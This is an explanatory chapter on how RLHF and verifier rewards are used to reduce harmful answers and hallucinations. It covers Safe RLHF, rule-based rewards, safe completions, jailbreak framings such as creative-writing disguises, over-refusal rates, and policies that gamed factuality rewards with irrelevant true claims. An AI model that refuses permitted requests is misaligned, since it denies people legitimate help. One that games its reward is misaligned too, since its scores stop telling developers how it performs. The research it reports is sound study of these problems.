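The training loop pushes the policy towards high scores, so it reduces harmful responses only if those responses score badly. Developers therefore write down what counts as harmful, collect prompts that provoke harmful answers, score the policy's answers for safety and combine that score with one for helpfulness. Combining the scores is the hard part because a response can be both harmful and very helpful to the user who asked for it, such as clear instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house.

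### Rules and prompts

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI set this up for an experiment. One set of rules sorted requests by subject: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Another set gave the right kind of answer for each type of request. Someone who wants help with a crime should get a short apology and a refusal, without a lecture. Someone who asks for ways to harm themselves should get a sympathetic reply that acknowledges their distress but still declines. And someone who wants a summary of a news report about a murder should simply get the summary. (Companies often call such rules a content policy, which has nothing to do with the policy that RLHF trains.)

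The training prompts also need to include requests like the news summary. Otherwise, a policy can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything that mentions murder. OpenAI's team used about 6,700 safety-related conversations and balanced requests the policy should refuse outright against those it should answer. Changing that balance could make the policy safer or less prone to false refusals, but not both.

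### Llama 2's switch between two scores

For Llama 2, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the policy gives two answers. The scores here are made up:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used if the prompt has no tag | Score used if the prompt has a tag |
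|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour petrol on the nest and light it | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Call pest control, or spray it at dusk in protective clothing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

On helpfulness alone, the first answer, which suggests petrol, would win. Under Meta's rule, the second answer wins whether or not the prompt is tagged. Suppose, however, that the first answer also advises keeping a bucket of water nearby, which raises its safety score to 0.16. On an untagged prompt, it would then be scored on its helpfulness, 0.80, and would win even though it still recommends starting a fire in a loft.

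A lot therefore depends on how well the cut-off separates safe answers from unsafe ones. At the 55% catch rate and 89% precision that Meta measured, for every 100 unsafe answers it would miss 45 and wrongly flag about 7 safe ones.

Those 7 false flags would become many more in ordinary conversation, where unsafe answers are rarer. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cut-off flagged about 5% of the safe answers. At those rates, 10,000 ordinary answers, 100 of them unsafe, would produce 55 correct flags and about 530 false ones. The real number of false flags is probably lower, because a cake recipe is easier to recognise as safe than a reply to an adversarial prompt. Still, each false flag gives a safe answer a low reward.

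The tags catch some of the unsafe answers that the cut-off misses, but helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt. If "I can't help with that" has a safety score of 0.95, it earns a higher reward than the sensible advice about the wasps.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) automatically adjusts the weight given to safety during training. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They were supposed to ignore harm when judging helpfulness, so detailed advice on becoming a serial killer would count as more helpful than a refusal.

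The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained a second model, the cost model, whose score c is higher for more harmful answers. Its loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log \sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log \sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

where answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, s is +1 for an answer that crowdworkers labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the same function as in DPO's loss.

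The first term is the usual loss for comparisons, which depends only on the gap between the two answers' costs. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 5 and a safe one a cost of 3. The first term is only 0.13 because the harmful answer has the higher cost, but the total loss is 3.18 because the safe answer's cost is above zero. Costs of 1 and −1 have the same gap but a total loss of 0.75.

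The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Developers can raise d to make the limit stricter. Training maximises r − λc and keeps adjusting λ, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the policy is within it. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.25, the harmful answer scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5. The scores are equal at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 the safe answer scores higher, 3 to 1.

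A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful answers. For example, four answers with costs of −3, −2, −2 and 3 average −1, which satisfies the limit when d is 0, even though the last answer is harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including one that gives a high-confidence guarantee and SafeDPO, which solves a similar problem without reinforcement learning. A guarantee about the cost model's scores does not rule out harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores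 as safe.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of the starting model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In comparisons judged by humans, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means the final model would beat the starting model in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

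In each of these rounds, which targeted harm directly, people labelled fresh answers from the model in training. After the first round, the policy already handled most of the known safety prompts, so researchers attacked it to find new ones. But no comparison run trained for equally long on the first round's labels alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of new prompts or extra training. The test set also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it resembled the training data. And Alpaca-7B was easy to improve, since about half its answers were harmful to begin with.

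The evidence for judging helpfulness and safety separately is better. The researchers had crowdworkers label the first round's answers again, this time choosing one overall winner. Agreement fell to about 62%, from 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. A policy trained on the combined labels became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The researchers also tried seven fixed values for the weight on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged these last comparisons, so the results depend on how it assesses harm.

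### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's experiment took most of the human labelling out of the safety score. Mu and colleagues broke their rules down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgemental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of those probabilities was added to the ordinary helpfulness score:

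$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here φ_i is the probability of statement i and w_i is its weight.

Suppose the policy should refuse a request, and the weights are 2 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −4 for disallowed content. Adding these weights to the helpfulness scores moves a harmful answer from 1.0 to −3.0, a polite refusal from 0.2 to 2.2, and a judgemental refusal from 0.3 to 1.3. The helpfulness model scored the judgemental refusal slightly higher than the polite one, but the rules reverse that order.

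To set the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality to each prompt and penalised any pair in which the better answer scored less than 1 point above the worse one. In the example, the polite refusal leads the preachy one by only 0.9, so that pair adds 0.1 to the loss. A laptop can fit the weights in minutes because there are so few of them. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune its instructions to the grading model.

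The team compared this with two other policies, one trained on human safety comparisons and one trained only to be helpful. For the first two columns of results, researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the last column, an automatic grader judged answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training data or reward | No disallowed content, human evaluation | Safe requests not refused, human evaluation | No disallowed content, WildChat |
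|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based version because it has the best F1 score, a kind of average of the first two columns. That's a fair choice for a general chatbot, but F1 counts a needless refusal as being as bad as a harmful answer, which few people would want for questions about nerve agents. The policy trained on human comparisons was the safest of the three. Its perfect score in the human evaluation is less impressive than it looks, because only 70 of the prompts called for a flat refusal, but it also let through far less harmful content on WildChat.

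Before this test, the first policy trained on the human comparisons had refused every safe request in the evaluation. Labellers had been asked for varied answers but not told how often to include a bad refusal of a safe request, and only about a third of the safe prompts had one. Across all the data, highly ranked refusals outnumbered badly ranked ones by three to one. Although the safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons, it taught the reward model that refusing a safe request was almost as good as answering it. The team added examples of bad refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the retrained version.

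Some labellers had also favoured replies that gave people at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Developers using rule-based rewards can fix such a problem by changing a rule, while those using human comparisons may have to collect the data again. Rule-based rewards need a capable grader, though. OpenAI's largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and its smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests.

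### Evidence from the first chat models

Crowdworkers found it much easier to provoke harmful answers from Bai and colleagues' helpful-only models than from models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. This is good evidence that human comparisons can reduce harmful responses. It isn't evidence that collecting new comparisons each week does so, because the weekly online data contained no red-teaming and all the harmlessness comparisons came from earlier models.

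InstructGPT's results were weaker. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for something toxic, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It also showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Training had mostly made the model better at following instructions, which reduces harm only when the instructions ask for harmless answers. One would expect this from its data, since few of the prompts were sensitive and labellers put helpfulness first.

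Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 to test the effect of adding more safety data. Every version used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of Meta's roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose steeply as safety data increased, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

This experiment probably didn't involve the loop, although Meta presents it as a test of safety data in RLHF. Meta refers back to its supervised fine-tuning procedure and describes training each version from the pretrained model for two epochs, or passes through the data, which is how developers fine-tune on a fixed set of answers. The scores also came from Meta's own reward models. So the experiment suggests that safety examples needn't make a model less helpful when there are nine times as many helpfulness examples, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement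 learning.

Another of Meta's comparisons is more directly relevant to the loop. Meta compared two versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one trained without them. The version trained with adversarial prompts gave far fewer answers with very low safety scores, and its helpfulness scores held steady. Both sets of scores again came from Meta's reward models.

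The finished Llama 2 models also did well with human raters on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. But their training had also included supervised learning on safe answers and context distillation, in which Meta generated answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" and then trained the model to answer that way without the instruction. Together with RLHF, these methods reduced toxicity from 24.6% for the largest pretrained model to nearly zero for the chat models.

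A low rate of harmful responses can be misleading. In the same human ratings, Falcon, a rival open model, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model both had violation rates of around 4%. Much of Falcon's low rate came from giving answers of only one or two sentences, which left little room for harm but were often not very useful.

### False refusals and safe completions

Meta also found that its model, when trained with all the safety data, wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate rose on both sets as Meta added safety data. A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about malware may run into false refusals every day, though people who ask about sweets will hardly notice them.

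Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training models to either comply or refuse is a problem because the choice depends on guessing the user's intentions from the prompt. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

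OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. For each answer, one score h between 0 and 1 measures helpfulness and another, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety rules. The reward is their product, h × s. An answer can also earn helpfulness indirectly, by explaining a refusal or suggesting something safe that would serve the user's purpose. With made-up scores for the pyrotechnics question:

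| Answer | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General principles and the relevant safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A refusal that explains itself and suggests a licensed technician | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal earns no more than the dangerous answer, so training rewards the policy for saying something safe instead of just refusing. Under Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts, the last three answers would have tied. However, multiplying the scores still lets a high value for one score partly offset a low value for the other. If the grader rated the full details as only a minor violation and gave them 0.7 for safety, they would earn the highest reward, 0.70.

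The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On requests from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour, outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's safety rules, so they weren't just checking whether the model had learnt them.

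Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on an automatic grader's scale from 1 to 4. This gain is less informative because much of it would come from adding some safety advice to a bare refusal, which raises the score from 1 to 2. The grader also marked slightly more answers to malicious requests for illicit help as unsafe, though the researchers think these were mostly minor.

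It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the loop, because the two models also had different supervised training. The safe-completion model's training taught it to choose between a direct answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. It is even harder to attribute the improvement to human comparisons. People wrote the safety rules and reviewed the results, but the safety score measures how well an answer follows those rules, not which of two answers people preferred.

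### Why safety training fails on unfamiliar prompts

People can still get harmful answers from models with safety training through jailbreaks, which disguise a request or build up to it over several messages. Early versions of Llama 2 that refused a direct request often complied when the same request was framed as creative writing.

The training prompts can't determine which rule the policy learns. "Don't give dangerous instructions" and "refuse when the user sounds malicious" earn the same reward if every dangerous request in training sounds malicious. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when someone asks for the same instructions politely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites work finding that refusal-based safety often stays shallow for this reason, relying more on the outward form of a refusal than on whether the answer is safe.

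The policy also stops learning from prompts it has mastered. In GRPO, for instance, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. If a policy safely refuses every known attack in much the same way, more training on those attacks will barely change it, even if a new attack would succeed immediately. Developers therefore need new adversarial prompts as much as new labels.

Repeated rounds of attacks and further training made Meta's 7-billion-parameter model harder to attack. At first, its red-teamers found an average of 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour. After several rounds, they found 0.45, or about one every two and a quarter hours, so a patient attacker could still succeed in an afternoon.

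### Harmful requests and false refusals in 2026

Companies now publish system cards with their models, documents that report safety tests among other things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, includes results on difficult conversations, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The figures are the share of answers that didn't break its rules:

| Type of content | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
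|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Newer models weren't consistently safer on these tests. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as their predecessors except on gore.

Failures are far rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and graded the answers automatically. It estimated that out of every 100,000 answers, about 8.6 would break its rules on harassment and about 70 would break its rules on sexual content.

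GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings.

Astra is also harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also runs tests in which a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

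None of these figures isolates the effect of human feedback. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its development, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Human comparisons may have contributed to the progress, but the cards provide no way to estimate how much.

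Anthropic's training is similarly mixed. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The 2022 constitution was a list of principles for an AI judge, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Under it, Claude should also put safety first when aims conflict, where "safety" means not undermining human oversight of AI, rather than refusing more requests.

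Training a model to refuse harmful requests can still make it refuse more legitimate ones. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Some refusals have little to do with how a company trained the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw Claude Fable 5 refuse about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another. In the first benchmark, the system labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through the task. This looks like a safeguard around the model rather than behavior learned from human comparisons. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that can block an answer, but it switches them off for the safety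 tests in its system cards. Outside testers usually get the whole system, so their refusal rates can't be compared with the system card results.

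## Using the loop against hallucinations in text

Training against hallucinations uses the same loop as training against harmful responses, but the score has to fall when an answer is false. Human comparisons produce such a score only when labellers notice the error, and early results from this approach were mixed. Newer methods replace the reward model with an automatic check against documents. They have cut hallucinations much further, though mostly in small models and as measured by automatic graders.

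### What human comparisons achieved

InstructGPT is the best-known example. Ouyang and colleagues report that it made something up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article.

This comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning did, because InstructGPT had also had supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a blog post from January 2022, includes results for models that had only the supervised stage. The figures combine models of three sizes:

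| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone cut the rate of made-up information to 7.8%. After reinforcement learning, the rate was more than twice as high. (OpenAI doesn't explain why the post has 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper 21%, but the supervised models did better than either figure.)

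It isn't clear why the rate rose. Labellers put helpfulness first when they compared answers, and a fuller summary can look more helpful while giving the model more chances to invent something. Tasks of this kind (summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction) also made up only 8.7% of the reward model's prompts.

Reinforcement learning did better on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The InstructGPT paper's summary puts truthful and informative answers at about twice GPT-3's rate, while its results section calls the gain in human ratings small but significant. Automatic grading of the 175-billion-parameter models shows how much depends on the prompt:

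| Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | InstructGPT (PPO plus pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 22.6% | 25.7% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Both | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary question-and-answer prompt, nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning. With the instruction alone, 87.9% of the PPO model's answers were true, but only 38.2% were both true and informative, so it avoided many falsehoods by giving uninformative answers. Results also depended on model size, and in the human ratings the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

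The same training could plausibly improve answers about misconceptions but make summaries less faithful, because labellers can spot a familiar myth more easily than an invented detail.

OpenAI had also told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspected that this made the policy hedge too much. Hedging doesn't always stop a model from making things up. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT falsely claimed that "some experts believe" it helps the brain leave its altered state, then correctly added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories.

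Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved their large models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and that the gain grew with model size. Those models were trained without the weekly online data, so the result isn't evidence that rounds of fresh labels reduce hallucinations. The larger RLHF models also beat their pretrained counterparts on every general benchmark in the comparison except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

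### Why models guess

Hallucinations begin in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task, telling true statements from plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate on the test:

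$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. The last two terms are often small. With birthdays, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one for each person, and pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models. When both terms are small, if a model misjudges 10% of the statements on the test, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

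Birthdays are especially hard because a model can't infer them from other facts about a person, so it has to have memorised them. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every statement in the data is true.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, though it models human text very poorly. Later training could teach a model to abstain only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training often fails because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

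Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 3 of them right and scores 73, but gives 27 false answers. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They are right about the incentive, but they didn't measure how much of the hallucination in today's models it causes. They also acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which fits InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA.

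### How large a penalty guessing needs

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the policy has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Guessing beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Guessing pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (always) |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

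A reward model has no explicit c, but its scores imply a threshold. In the earlier three-answer example, the correct answer scored 2, the partly false one 1 and "I don't know" 0. Even the partly false answer outscored "I don't know", so guessing was the better choice at any level of confidence. If "I don't know" scored 1 and the partly false answer 0, guessing would be better only above 50% confidence.

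Errors that labellers miss weaken the penalty. Suppose the developers set the penalty c to 3, but labellers catch only a quarter of the wrong answers and score the rest as right. A wrong answer then earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as an abstention, so the policy gains by guessing however unsure it is. Restoring the intended threshold of 75% would require a penalty of 15 for each error labellers catch.

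A penalty also works only if the policy has some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models have this information, since a model's internal activity and its stated certainty when asked both help predict whether it is right.

### Replacing human judgement with a verifier

With a verifier reward, training still updates the policy using scores for the answers it writes, but the scores come from a program that retrieves documents and a language model that judges whether they support the answer. This is online reinforcement learning, but it isn't RLHF in the strict sense, because the scorer is neither human nor trained on human comparisons.

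VeriScore, a common checker for long answers, splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses a language model to check which claims the evidence supports. If it finds support for 30 of 40 claims, the answer's factual precision is 75% and its hallucination rate is 25%.

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for a loop that scores thousands of them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supervised fine-tuning on some of its own most accurate answers, then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 questions.

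They expected a policy to exploit a reward for precision alone, because stating one correct fact is much easier than stating 50 without a mistake. An answer could also score well by reciting true facts that have nothing to do with the question. Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to the factual precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third part, B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. This part is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

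Here are some made-up answers to a question about a little-known lawyer, with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1:

| Answer | Supported claims | First part | B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts about the lawyer | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A full biography with some errors | 30 of 40 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A long account of immigration law | 45 of 46 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

The relevance bonus lifts the full biography above the three facts, which would otherwise score slightly higher, but the irrelevant account still scores higher than both. At a weight of 0.1, the bonus can decide between answers of similar precision but can't make up for a large difference between them. In an early experiment, a policy produced a similarly irrelevant answer to a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes. The answer began with a disclaimer that the policy had few details about his work, then listed many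 correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained policies with different versions of the reward. The results are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better overall:

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
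| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Despite the warning, rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed in this experiment. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+1" in the formula may have helped, since an answer with one claim scores only 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all are correct. The policy instead exploited the reward by adding true statements that were less relevant to the question. Rewarding detail as well made answers even less relevant, although both factuality measures improved.

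The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, and gave detail, the third part of the reward, a weight of 0. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and the hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Results varied a lot by subject, and on biographies only 47.1% of the trained model's claims had support.

No person checked these results, because human fact-checking of long answers costs an estimated $4 per answer. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so the policy may have merely learnt one checker's quirks. The researchers reduced this risk, but didn't remove it, by using different language models inside VeriScore for training and grading.

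### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts were real chatbot conversations that contained checkable facts, and up to ten web pages were saved for each one in advance. During training, the program picked the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then compared the whole answer with these passages in one pass. This method was two to four times as fast as VeriScore because it didn't check claims one at a time.

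An answer can be false without contradicting the retrieved passages. If the policy invents a minor award for a scientist and none of the passages mentions the scientist's awards, the answer can still earn a reward of 1. But a true claim doesn't lose the reward just because the search missed the page that supports it.

The researchers compared several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short questions allowed "I don't know":

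| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| Offline DPO on more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, general quality score from a model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
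| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The three online runs used the same starting model and the same update method, GRPO, but had very different effects on hallucination. In the run that used a language model's general quality score from 0 to 10 as the reward, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this score by only 0.1. Training on the policy's own new answers doesn't reduce hallucinations if the reward barely penalizes them.

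The all-or-nothing reward gave the lowest hallucination rates and kept answer quality almost unchanged, while the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. This agrees with what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone. The VeriScore policy drifted towards broad, trivially true statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a 50% threshold, and having the verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10. In both cases the policies exploited the checkers' biases towards certain styles, so a binary score isn't enough by itself, and it also seems to matter that the verifier assesses the answer as a whole.

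### How the policy learns to abstain

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering therefore never earns more than abstaining, however confident the policy is, and a policy could get a perfect score by abstaining on every question. Only the KL penalty discourages this.

The ideal solution of the training objective shows how this works. Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so they stay in the same proportion as in the reference model, and only wrong answers lose probability. Take one question that the reference model often gets right and another that it almost never does, with η = 0.25:

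| Answer | Familiar question, before | Familiar question, after | Obscure question, before | Obscure question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The policy answers the familiar question more often than it abstains, and mostly abstains on the obscure one, even though nobody labelled either question as easy or hard. This depends on the reference model already abstaining sometimes.

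Qwen3-8B gave similar results. On PopQA, a set of short questions about many little-known subjects, the trained policy abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge.

With the option to abstain, this policy answered about 18% of the PopQA questions correctly, down from about 20%, while wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. An ordinary benchmark, which counts only right answers, would still score it about 2 points lower. If each wrong answer subtracted 1 point, the score per 100 questions would rise from about −51 to −9.

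### The trouble with long answers

An all-or-nothing reward penalizes long answers. If each claim in an answer has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 82% for 10 claims, 36% for 50, and 2% for 200. If every answer in a group contains an error that the verifier catches, all the rewards are 0 and the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO.

The policy can raise its chance of a reward by leaving claims out, and the pressure to do so is strongest for the claims most likely to be wrong. Dropping one claim that is 98% likely to be correct from the 50-claim answer raises the chance of a reward only from 36.4% to 37.2%. If one of the claims were only 50% likely to be correct, dropping it would double the chance.

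Qwen3-8B's biographies changed in this way. They became much shorter, and the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Most of the lost claims were false, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

This balance is sensitive to the KL coefficient. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set it to 0.001, the policy earned the reward with answers so short that their quality suffered. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The right setting probably depends on the model, since the 8-billion-parameter policy in the main experiment trained at 0.001.

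### Rewarding coverage and blaming single claims

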